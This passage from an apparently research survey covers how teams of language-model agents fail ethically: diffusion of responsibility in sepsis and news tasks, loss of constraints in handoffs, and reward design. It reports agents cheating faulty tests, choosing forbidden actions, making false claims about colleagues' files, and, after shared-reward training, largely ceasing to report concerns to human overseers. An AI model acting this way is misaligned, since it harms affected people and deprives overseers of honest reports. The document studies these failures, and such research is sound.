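*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared a flat consultancy of eleven agents with a hierarchy of twelve in which a partner delegates through four managers. With Claude Opus 4.7 and instructions that put business first, both scored lower for ethics than a single agent, the flat team by 0.81 points and the hierarchy by 0.95. Many single-agent runs lacked scores, though, and in the four scenarios with complete data the flat team had the larger drop (0.68 points, against 0.51 for the hierarchy). Neither paper finds that more layers make things worse, but neither tests a hierarchy with more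 than a few.

The choice of model strongly affected the results. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, released three months after Opus 4.1. They suspect that Anthropic had given Opus 4.5 extra training to behave safely as an agent.

| Organisation's ethics score minus the single agent's (0 to 1) | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis | −0.15 | −0.01 |
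| News recommender | −0.14 | No significant change |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation than Opus 4.1, but single agents and organisations improved by about the same amount, so the gap between them remained.

Shen and colleagues found no comparable gap with two OpenAI models, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's models work safely in teams. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in an organisation, perhaps because it wasn't trained on Claude's constitution, so it had little ethical advantage to lose by this measure. GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format, so its organisations barely functioned and often did worse than a single agent on business too.

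Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether better models will close the gap, as the results for Opus 4.5 might suggest. They ran the two software tasks with five Claude models, the most capable of which was Mythos Preview. The table shows how many percentage points the team's safety score was below the single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
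| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a team's good result on one task is weak evidence of how a team of the same agents will do on another.

The safety score for sepsis is the percentage of cases that the program catches. Teams of Mythos Preview agents caught at most 41% on average, even if single agents caught every case. The tasks require a program that catches at least 95% of cases and costs no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program can do both. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis. A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14 people, so it misses at least half the cases. One that catches 27 of the 28 costs at least $1,445 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard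 because, in their view, it shows what an informed and well-meaning decision-maker would do. Someone who took the budget more literally might judge some of the teams less harshly.

### Review by colleagues

Better review is an obvious remedy, since one coder had approved another's harmful script. Shen and colleagues mention that simple forms of review don't close the gap, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested several forms in detail.

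Their basic team has a project manager and eight coders. The manager splits the task into eight modules and hands one to each coder, and the coders can't message each other. With review, a coder must submit each module to a reviewer, who either approves it or asks for changes, and the coder keeps revising until the reviewer approves. The reviewer could be one of three kinds:

- a separate agent assigned to that coder
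- another coder on the team
- the project manager

In three more versions, reviewers had instructions to consider how the module would affect the whole system, test its safety, and request changes if they had any safety concern.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared the teams with two kinds of single agent, one with ordinary instructions and one with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. None of the six kinds of review reliably brought teams up to the single agents' level on either task. The failure of the safety-focused reviews is more surprising, because those reviewers had explicit instructions to look beyond the module. The project manager's reviews also failed, although the manager knew both goals and had assigned every part. As the lowest common ancestor of all eight coders, it was well placed to catch a conflict between modules.

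Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the gap on the sepsis task either. Teams did better when one coder was responsible for safety and had the authority to change anyone's code, especially when there was also a written safety specification. A later section covers this remedy.

### Partial sight or diffused responsibility?

The ticket that didn't mention misinformation is the clearest sign in these transcripts that seeing only part of a task can lead an agent to cause harm. The coder that received it hadn't been told to avoid what it did, and a different agent in the tree knew the full task. Shen and colleagues similarly describe agents that saw only part of the problem and so couldn't weigh ethics against profit.

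But partial sight doesn't fully explain what happened, because all the agents in the software team could see the shared files as well as their own tickets. In the follow-up, any of them could also run commands, so a coder who wondered whether the finished program missed sepsis cases could have tested it. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) describes a clearer case of partial sight, in which a marketing agent learns about a bug fix in a project called Titan and sees it as good news worth sharing. The project is confidential, but that fact appears only in the research department's private records, so the marketing agent couldn't have looked it up, however conscientious it was.

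Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the main problem in their sepsis teams was diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group tend to leave a problem for someone else. They had a language model read every transcript and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was harming patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to do each of these things, even though a team had nine agents who could have. Some agents who noticed the harm said that somebody else should fix it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or said nothing.

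To see how much of the gap this behaviour explains, the researchers recalculated it, controlling for one more of the three steps each time. If teams do worse only because they skip these steps, the gap should disappear once all three are controlled for.

| What the comparison allows for | Sepsis gap (points) | News gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 12 |
| Testing | 18 | 11 |
| Testing and noticing harm | 17 | 11 |
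| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 4 | 10 |

On the sepsis task, the three steps account for 84% of the gap. The first two are about seeing the problem. A coder who never ran the whole program saw only part of it but could have seen more. These two steps account for about 7 of the 24 points, and attempts to fix the problem account for another 13. The split is rough, since an agent can only fix harm it has noticed, but it suggests that teams lost more points because they didn't try to fix problems than because they didn't look for them.

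The explanation works much less well for the news recommender, where the three steps account for only 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance. Agents rarely noticed misinformation on this task, and no basic Mythos Preview team noticed any, yet Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

The researchers assigned agents to teams or to work alone, but they didn't control which runs included a test or a fix, so something else about those runs may have produced their better scores. The model that read the transcripts also had information about how each run turned out, which could have influenced what it looked for, although it had to support every finding with a quotation.

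A more direct check is to supply the missing information. In some runs, the project manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and gave them to every coder. Averaged over the five models, this recovered 15 of the 24 points on the sepsis task and 5 of the 12 on the news task. The coders chose differently once they had the requirements, as we would expect if partial sight was part of the problem. But the effect varied widely on the sepsis task, from nearly the whole gap with Mythos Preview to about a fifth with Opus 4.6. Coders who had the document were also no more likely to test the whole program or notice harm. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the document mostly made coders more careful with their own modules.

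In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that two agents facing a decision can avoid diffusing responsibility only by letting one of them decide alone. A larger group can avoid it by electing one agent to decide. But their definition concerns who can be blamed for an outcome, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues measure whether agents in a team neglect what they would have done alone. The theorem is consistent with the finding that a single responsible coder helped more than eight, but it doesn't explain why the eight didn't act.

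### Changing what an agent sees

The best way to isolate the effect of partial sight would be to keep the team the same and change only what its members can see. A few experiments from 2026 come close to this, though none uses the consultancy or the two software tasks.

Anthropic published a broad study of groups of agents in August 2026. According to 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese account of the study, one test divided the facts needed for a decision among several agents. Most groups had trouble combining what they knew. The best groups chose the right option about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the facts. This is more direct evidence of the effect of partial sight than any transcript, because the researchers decided what each agent knew. However, the test involved no ethical conflict. The result also reflects how well the agents communicated, since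 a group that shared its facts perfectly could have matched the single agent.

In the same study, instructions to be more sceptical led agents to reject correct objections, while more open agents were easier to manipulate. The consultancy agents who ignored their colleagues' concerns may also have struggled to judge which messages to take seriously.

Seeing more can also make agents behave worse. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports 17 experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, in which agents wrote programs that had to pass a faulty automated test. Their instructions forbade cheating the test, and they could report the fault. In one team experiment, 94% of agents that had seen a colleague's shortcut accepted broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. Extra information can't hurt a team that uses the best decision rules, but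 these agents took the accepted shortcut as a sign of what was allowed.

Vaid's results also give little reason to rely on review. In a separate experiment, 59 of 172 workers broke the rule even though a reviewing agent rejected nearly every improper solution. Models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than any model in the sepsis tests, identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. Vaid planted the first violation in most of the experiments, so they measure how cheating spreads more than how often it starts.

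Agents may put in less effort even without seeing their colleagues' work. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports 22,500 runs in which telling a model that its peers agreed on an answer could make it put in less effort. Some models worked out the correct answer but gave the majority's answer instead. Nobody had hidden anything from these models, so partial sight can't explain their mistakes. A reviewer who approves work because others seem satisfied with it may be doing much the same thing.

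*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) varied whether workers knew that an orchestrator was directing them. Every group completed its task perfectly, so the task was too easy to show whether this knowledge affected the work.

### Poor teamwork and divided loyalties

Some of the gap may come from agents that are bad at working together. GPT-5-mini's trouble with email is an obvious case, but stronger models have problems too. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on Anthropic's August study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 made conflicting changes to a shared coding project, and nobody merged them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided such conflicts by keeping to their own files, but an agent that does this is unlikely to notice if the combined program is harmful.

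The same models can work well together when a task divides into independent parts. In another part of the study, 45 agents shared a forum while they searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. 冷眸 reports that Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws this way, compared with 21 when they searched separately. The coordinated group used about four times as much computation and searched more code. In the code that both groups searched, they used about the same amount of computation per flaw. Each flaw is useful whatever the other agents find, whereas a sepsis module is safe only if it works with the other seven.

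Groups can also be stricter than individuals. In *CuriousTogether* (2026), language models judged whether excuses and actions in difficult moral cases were acceptable. Single agents leaned towards "acceptable", while groups that discussed a case and voted leaned towards "unacceptable". The groups were better at spotting subtle violations but sometimes rejected reasonable excuses. Their members all discussed the same question instead of each taking a piece of it, which may be why they didn't overlook the ethical issue.

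The agents in the experiments described so far all worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different user, as the loyal controllers in the earlier theory do. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four settings where simulated users share something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some teams stalled as they grew.

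This is the closest of these experiments to the four workers and their shortcuts, and it extends the evidence beyond Claude. But unlike a personal agent, an agent that serves everybody receives all the requests and has a reason to weigh them all. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much of the damage came from missing information and how much from loyalty to one user. Giving every personal agent the full list of requests, while leaving it loyal to its own user, would help separate the two.

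## What is lost in handoffs between agents

In the sepsis and news experiments, the parts of the program depended on each other, which makes it hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad handoff or from bad teamwork. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) studies a much simpler job, in which an orchestrator sends subagents to look up unrelated facts on the web.

A typical request asks for the publication years of five books. Others ask for the growth rates of four economies, the ages of Nobel laureates when they won, or the launch years of four products. The researchers ran each request in four ways:

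- A model answers from memory.
- A single agent searches the web itself.
- An orchestrator that can't search the web has to delegate every item to a subagent that can.
- The orchestrator may delegate an item or answer it from memory.

The orchestrator and its subagents ran on the same model. Each subagent started with a fresh context and sent back only its final answer. Together, the subagents could make up to twice as many searches as the single agent. The table shows average accuracy across four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

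| | Facts from before the models' training data ended | Later facts |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Required delegation | 77% | 66% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |

Delegation made little difference on questions the models might have been able to answer from memory, but lowered accuracy by about ten points on questions they couldn't. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5's accuracy on growth rates for 2025 fell from 89% when it worked alone to 35% when it had to delegate, while Alibaba's Qwen model did better when it had to delegate in six of its eight tests. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may delegate better.

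### Wrong guesses, silent failures and repeated questions

Some orchestrators changed the question when they passed it to a subagent. A user asked GPT-5 for the release year of "The Night We Met", a 2026 novel. GPT-5 sent its subagent a question about a song with the same title, and the subagent returned 2015, the correct year for the song.

GPT-5 often told its subagents what kind of work a title was. For the 2026 books, that detail was right only 4% to 6% of the time, compared with 63% when GPT-5 searched alone. A single agent can drop a wrong guess because it sees the guess next to the search results, but a subagent may treat the guess as part of its instructions. One subagent, told to look for a film called "The Calamity Club", saw the 2026 novel of that name three times in its search results. It still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted that answer.

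Information was also lost when subagents reported back to the orchestrator. Many websites refuse automated visitors. On items where this happened, single agents still got 73% right, compared with 54% under required delegation and 52% under optional delegation. In one trace, a subagent couldn't open a World Bank page and didn't mention this in its answer, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same obstacle. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the delegated runs met more refusals and the affected items may have been harder.

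In a test on the 2025 growth rates, Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report their failures, which should help if silence about failures were the main problem. With required delegation, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 35% to 44%, but the accuracy of OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b fell from 73% to 64%.

Orchestrators also rejected or rechecked correct answers. One received the right year for a novel, 2016, and rejected it because it recalled the year as 2022. Orchestrators openly disagreed with only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers, but they sent out the same task again after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% about newer ones. Repeating a task can be reasonable when the answer arrives without its evidence, because an orchestrator that sees only "2016" or "1913" can't tell whether a subagent found a good source or guessed.

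### What a builder had to write down

Anthropic had similar trouble building the research feature of its Claude assistant, in which a lead agent plans a search and assigns parts of it to subagents. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the lead agent at first gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

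The engineers concluded that every subtask needs four things:

- an objective
- a format for the answer
- guidance on which tools and sources to use
- clear boundaries

Task boundaries matter because a subagent can't see what its siblings are doing. Only the lead agent, their lowest common ancestor, can keep them from duplicating work or leaving a gap. The engineers also had to tell the lead agent how much effort to spend on a question, from one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact to more than ten subagents for complex research. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query.

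The finished system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own tests. Differences in the tasks and in the amount of computation may partly explain why this seems to contradict the results above. One of Anthropic's tasks was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which takes far more searching than finding the publication years of five books. Anthropic's multi-agent systems also processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, while its single agents processed about 4 times as much. On a separate web-browsing test, the amount of text processed explained 80% of the variation in scores, so some of the gain probably came from searching more, not from dividing the work. Anthropic says multi-agent systems are a poor fit for jobs where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other.

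### A condition that becomes a remark

A handoff can include every important fact and still fail to convey that one of them rules out an action. Suppose a company wants to send a document to a supplier before a deadline. A reviewer notes that the required security approval is missing, so nobody may send the document yet. The agent writing the handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that can wait. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and tries to send the document anyway.

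*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,296 trials of this kind. In every trial, the reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle. The researchers varied the handoff, which the last agent had to rely on because it couldn't see the full policy.

| What the handoff does with the condition | Condition loses its force | Last agent chooses a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
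| Passes it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Folds it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Leaves it for somebody else to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compresses it over several simulated handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The researchers set up each kind of distortion on purpose and told the last agent to trust the handoff and not to treat a mere caveat as an obstacle, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary handoffs fail. The table does show that wording matters as well as content. Compression damaged more conditions than leaving them to somebody else did, but it led to only about half as many forbidden actions. Perhaps reading that somebody else will handle the problem makes an agent more likely to go ahead than reading a vague summary does.

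Sun and colleagues also restored the full condition in 64 handoffs, most of them damaged. The last agent chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs with the original handoffs and in none with the repaired ones. The agents would obey the condition, but they couldn't tell from the original handoffs that it was binding. The project manager caused a similar loss, though by omission, when it left misinformation out of its tickets.

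### Prohibitions in a long conversation

An agent may also stop following a rule before it hands anything over. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested how well single agents follow rules as a conversation gets longer. Each agent investigated a fault in a web application. Early on, it read eight formatting rules, three about what every answer must include and five about what it must avoid. At some point between turns 5 and 25, it had to write a detailed report, which a program checked against the rules.

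Gamage tested 12 models but has results for each rule from only four. The table shows how often those four followed three of the rules in reports written at turns 5 and 25.

| Model | Never use bullet points | Include the incident number | End with a set marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% → 20% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% → 63% | 37% → 100% | 43% → 87% |
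| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The result is clearest for Mistral Large 3, which avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but almost never left out something it was told to include. Gamage suggests that the model gives the rules less attention as text accumulates. Another possible reason is that required phrases in the agent's earlier answers remind it of the rule, while avoiding a bullet point leaves no reminder.

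These data don't fully support the paper's general claim that prohibitions fade while requirements hold. Most of the other prohibitions held well. For example, Mistral's reports never contained the forbidden word "however" at turn 25, though its compliance with a ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%. Qwen often broke a requirement, and Nemotron followed the requirements better as the conversation went on. Gemma broke almost no rules.

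The experiment has no handoffs, so we can only infer what would happen in a tree of agents, where handoffs could either help or hurt. After a long stretch of work, an orchestrator might forget a prohibition and leave it out of the next subtask, so no agent below would receive it. But a subagent starts with a short context, so a prohibition restated in its task would be fresh. The rules in the experiment were also about formatting, and agents might follow a ban on revealing passwords for much longer.

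A root agent can check that every report from the agents below it includes the incident number, but this check doesn't show whether those agents did anything they were forbidden to do.

### Do the losses compound?

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a simple formula for a chain of delegation. If each handoff loses a share e of the original intent, the share lost after k handoffs is

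1 − (1 − e)^k

With e = 0.03, the loss is 14.1% after five handoffs and 26.3% after ten. Darapaneni and colleagues call this a conceptual model. They chose 3% as an illustration and list how real chains behave as an open question.

In a tree, k is the number of levels a message crosses, which can be small even if there are many agents. If the root has ten subordinates, each with ten workers, and each handoff has a chance e = 3% of dropping a particular prohibition, then any one worker has only a 5.9% chance of missing it. But one uninformed worker may be enough to cause harm. The tree has 110 handoffs, and the chance that all of them pass on the prohibition is 0.97^110, or about 3.5%, so there is about a 96.5% chance that at least one worker won't have it.

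This calculation assumes losses are independent, which is doubtful when every agent runs on the same model. Suppose 3% of instructions are so awkward that every agent drops them, and the rest always survive. The first handoff still loses 3%, but the next nine lose nothing. The loss rate could also rise with each handoff, because an instruction that one agent has weakened may be easier for the next to drop. "Don't send without approval" might become "approval is pending" and then disappear.

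The formula also assumes that nobody recovers what is lost. If each recipient had a 50% chance of noticing a missing instruction and restoring it, the loss would level off at 0.03/(0.03 + 0.5), or about 5.7%, however long the chain. But recipients without access to the original would struggle to notice that something is missing.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested real chains of agents on 56 small games with hidden rules, and its results show what the formula leaves out. In one version, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. A note of that length can hold enough information to win, since agents that received one from the game's designer nearly always won.

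All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight rounds, the chain had made about as much progress as the single agent had after four. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history was lost in the handoffs. The chain still made progress because each agent added something it had learned. The formula doesn't account for this, since it assumes that the message starts complete and can only shrink.

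Liu then changed one thing at a time. The loss disappeared when each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, so changing agents did no harm in itself. In another version, the next agent still got only 300 characters, but the agent writing them could read the complete record instead of just the previous note and its own round. This recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the chain lost most, at least with the stronger models.

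Most of the damage therefore came from summarising summaries. Repeated handoffs did more harm than a single one, which partly supports the idea behind the formula, but no fixed value of e describes the loss. Some rules only become clear after several rounds, and an agent that has seen one round and a short note can't pass on a rule it hasn't worked out. A middle controller that combines its subordinates' summaries may likewise miss a pattern that shows up only in the details.

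### Reading causes from records

These experiments control what each agent receives. Traces, which record agents' messages and actions as they work, show which failures arise without that control. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures in 1,642 traces.

| Kind of failure | Share of failures, all traces | Share in a subset of 210 traces |
|---|---|---|
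| Specification and system design | 44.2% | 41.8% |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | 36.9% |
| Verification of the work | 23.5% | 21.3% |

These are shares of the failures found, so they don't give the chance that a run will fail. A language model assigned most of the labels. The first category also covers more than bad instructions, since it includes repeating steps (15.7% of all failures) and not knowing when to stop (12.4%).

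Failures to pass on information look surprisingly rare. Withholding information accounts for 0.85% of failures, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%, and losing part of the conversation's history for 2.8%. Omissions may be undercounted, because whoever labels a trace can see what an agent wrote but has to work out what it should have written.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with newer models, in which agents worked for different people or organisations and each had private files. When agents delegated a subtask, they frequently dropped, narrowed or widened a limit such as a maximum price or a need for approval. Many didn't contact a colleague unless the task specified which documents that colleague held. One agent working on an antitrust case listed an expert's report as "not provided", although an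 agent in its directory had the report and nobody had asked for it.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no trace in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Some agents reran calculations, but when one agent wrongly said it had no access to something, the others believed it and stopped trying. In terms of the compounding model, agents corrected almost none of these errors.

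A trace can show where information was lost. If a limit appears in the orchestrator's instructions but not in the subagent's task, it was lost in the handoff between them. When users complained that Anthropic's research agents missed obvious information, the engineers couldn't tell whether the agents had searched badly, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools until they recorded every step.

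Finding where information was lost doesn't prove that the loss caused the failure. A subagent that never received a limit might have ignored it anyway. And as Cemri and colleagues point out, an agent that acts without an important fact may never have received it, may have ignored it, or may have lost it from its own history.

An agent's motives are even harder to determine. A false "not provided" reads the same whether the agent was careless or lying. To check the claim, an investigator needs separate logs of the files each agent could reach. Even then, the logs may not show why an agent made a false statement.

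Sun and colleagues repaired a handoff and ran the task again, which gives stronger evidence about causes. Cemri and colleagues made broader changes to the design of agent teams, which raised success by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another. Those gains show that design matters, but we can't tell from them which message was at fault, because the changes affected many messages at once.

Reading only the traces of failed runs also misses damaged handoffs that happened to do no harm. When Sun and colleagues told the last agent to check for authorisation before acting, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs still failed to present the condition as binding. Someone counting only bad outcomes would have missed most of these failures, which could still cause harm if the agent receiving the handoff didn't check.

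## Tests of remedies in language-model hierarchies

Extra review rarely made teams of agents perform as well as a single agent, and newer models closed the gap on some tasks but widened it on others. Researchers have also tried to repair the hierarchy itself by giving agents clearer goals, different rewards, more context, or rules that they cannot drop when handing off work.

The root may judge a controller by the wrong share of the outcome, an instruction may lose a constraint as it passes down, or a report may lose facts as it passes up. Each repair suits some of these faults better than others. Some repairs have results from controlled tests, while others are still mostly proposals.

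### Turning preferences into a checklist

In *ARCANE*, a manager agent questions a stakeholder, meaning whoever the work is for, and turns the answers into a checklist for a worker agent. The framework treats this as a problem with two levels:

Manager: choose the checklist that leads to the highest E[U\*(y)]

Worker: given the checklist, produce the output y with the highest û(y)

U\* is the stakeholder's true utility, which neither agent can observe directly. The worker aims at a proxy instead:

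û(y) = w₁v₁(y) + … + wₘvₘ(y)

Here vⱼ is how well the output meets criterion j, from 0 to 1, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. Programs check some criteria, such as whether a file has the right format, and language models judge others, such as whether a report is clear. The distance between the two utilities is E[(U\*(y) − û(y))²].

*ARCANE* counts a proxy as aligned if it ranks outputs in the same order as the stakeholder would, because a small distance between the checklist's scores and the true values doesn't guarantee a good choice. If two outputs are worth 0.50 and 0.52 and the checklist scores them 0.52 and 0.50, the worker picks the wrong one. If they are worth 0.2 and 0.8 and the checklist scores them 0.1 and 0.4, the worker picks the right one even though the distance is much larger.

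The test used 44 office tasks, such as preparing spreadsheets and documents, with checklists written by experts as the true utility. The worker made either one attempt or eight, and when it made eight, the system picked the best.

| What guides the worker | Average score, one attempt | Average score, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Checklist from a manager trained on examples | 0.59 | 0.68 |
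| Checklist from a manager also trained by trial and error | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| The experts' own checklist | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With one attempt, the checklist serves only as instructions to the worker, and the best learned version added 0.04. With eight attempts, the manager also used it to choose among the results, and the gain rose to 0.16. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from judging finished work better rather than from instructing the worker. The last stage of training also helped less consistently than the averages suggest. With eight attempts, it improved the result on 22 tasks and worsened it on 19.

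A checklist mainly helps when a constraint gets lost on its way down the hierarchy, because anyone can read the list and see what is missing. It could also correct a worker's score, if the manager judges the worker by the same list. But the experiments had only one worker, so they don't show whether checklists for several workers would fit together. A checklist can also capture one stakeholder's wishes perfectly and leave out everyone else's. In the four-worker example, the shortcut would score +4 on a list written by A1's group.

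### Feedback for each role

Language-model agents in a team usually share the same general training, whatever jobs the orchestrator gives them. In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes them drift towards the same generic behaviour. They prove that if two agents start with similar beliefs about their roles and receive similar evidence, they will probably choose the same action. When their roles call for different actions, at least one will probably be wrong. A reward model built around one shared objective can't correct this, because it doesn't distinguish between roles.

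Ye and colleagues add a small, separate model without changing the agents' training. This model reads the record of the team's work, identifies the agent and the step that went wrong, and suggests a correction. They trained it on records that human experts had checked. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Test | Single agent | Team | Team with feedback |
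|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 95.7 | 91.5 | 96.3 |
| Chemistry | 73.2 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
| Physics | 82.4 | 61.8 | 76.5 |
| 2024 maths competition | 16.7 | 23.3 | 40.0 |
| 2025 maths competition | 10.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

(The sixth test, on data analysis, has two different scores in the paper for the team with feedback, 31.2 and 35.0. The team without feedback scored 30.7.)

In the first three tests, feedback mostly made up for losses caused by splitting the work. The clearest gain beyond that was in the 2024 competition, where feedback raised the team's score from 7 correct answers out of 30 to 12. Extra computation doesn't explain this gain, because feedback added only about 6% to the team's tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and a single agent that made 15 attempts used more tokens than the team but got 9 right.

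The feedback helped even though it was often wrong. In a separate fault-finding test, the small model identified the right agent 61% of the time and the right step 33% of the time. Ye and colleagues also report larger gains in larger teams, but the gain for teams of six or more is based on six tasks, and feedback fixed one of them.

A direct test of roles used a solver, a checker that was meant to check the answer without solving the problem again, and a reporter that only had to format it. Without feedback, pairs of agents did equivalent work in 58.3% of comparisons, and only 34.2% of actions fitted the agent's role. With feedback, equivalent work fell to 29.5% of comparisons, and the share of actions that fitted the role rose to 59.6%.

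### Does a separate reward narrow an agent's view?

Less overlap means less duplicated work, but not necessarily less conflict, which Ye and colleagues didn't measure. Overlap can even be useful. The coders in the sepsis teams might have saved patients if more of them had looked beyond their own modules and tested the whole program.

Whether a separate signal narrows an agent's view depends on the information used to produce the signal. Ye and colleagues' small model takes the whole team's record as input, so its feedback, unlike a reward based only on the agent's own output, can give an agent information about effects it never saw.

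In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), each agent's reward is α times the team's result plus a local score for its role. In one example, a coder writes a program and a tester writes tests for it. The tester's local score is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes, so tests that check nothing would get a full score.

Whether the local score does harm depends on α, the weight on the team's result. Suppose such empty tests score 1 locally and leave the team's result at 0.6, while demanding tests, a few of them mistaken, score 0.8 and raise the team's result to 0.75. With α = 1, the tester gets 1.6 for empty tests and 1.55 for demanding ones, so it learns to write empty ones. With α = 2, the totals are 2.2 and 2.3, so it learns to write demanding ones.

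*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* proves more generally that when several agents write answers and a router uses only one, rewarding only the chosen agent teaches each agent to win the router's choice. The resulting bias equals the reward the agent takes from its competitors. For example, an agent that is right 60% of the time gains 0.6 by taking a question from one that is right 90% of the time, while the system loses 0.3. This is a spillover in the sense used in the first section. Rewarding each agent for its contribution to the total removes the bias, and nine agents trained this way also learned faster than when they all received the same reward.

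Rewarding a controller for its own role can therefore make the wrong-share fault worse, while rewarding it for its contribution can fix the fault. As with difference rewards, the contribution is hard to work out. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes dividing credit for a success among individual messages and blaming a failure on the first message that contained an error. It presents a theoretical framework without experiments.

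Rewards can also target what agents tell each other, which is relevant when reports omit facts. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a method that scores agents separately for sharing information, requesting it, and the answer each one reaches privately. A message can earn credit for one useful statement even if the rest is repetition. Models rarely ask useful questions early in training, so the method adds a few demonstrations when asking a question would be best.

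A role can also be deliberately broad, like that of the safety coder who helped Srinivasan and colleagues' teams. The coder had a written safety specification, which restored constraints that the tickets might have dropped, and could fix a problem in anyone's code. The project manager had the same overview but could only ask for changes.

### One reward for everybody

The opposite approach is to give every agent the team's reward and nothing else. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way in *Avalon-M1*. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, which all run on the same model and share a message board. Every agent receives the same reward, with no estimate of its individual contribution.

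Some of the results are encouraging. During training, the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%, and the share in which a member reviewed a teammate's work rose from 40% to 67%. The teams improved even though they shared a reward, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes can encourage free-riding.

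However, the agents became less likely to report problems to humans. In one simulated scenario, they could take control from a human committee. None ever did, but the share of runs in which an agent reported a concern to an independent inspector fell from 100% early in training to at most 7%. In another, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. They refused throughout, but the share of runs in which an agent reported to the humans in charge fell from 77% to zero. In a third, about a falsified safety document, reporting fell by almost half and then largely recovered.

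Zarov and colleagues suspect that this happened because nothing in training rewarded reports to outsiders. They had no comparison model trained with individual rewards, so the shared reward may not be the cause. But the pattern fits the incentives, since a team reward makes each agent count its teammates' results and not those of people outside the team. In a game between two teams, the trained agents spent much less on harming their rivals than they had early on, but they never gave more than 1% of what they could to a fund that would have helped both teams.

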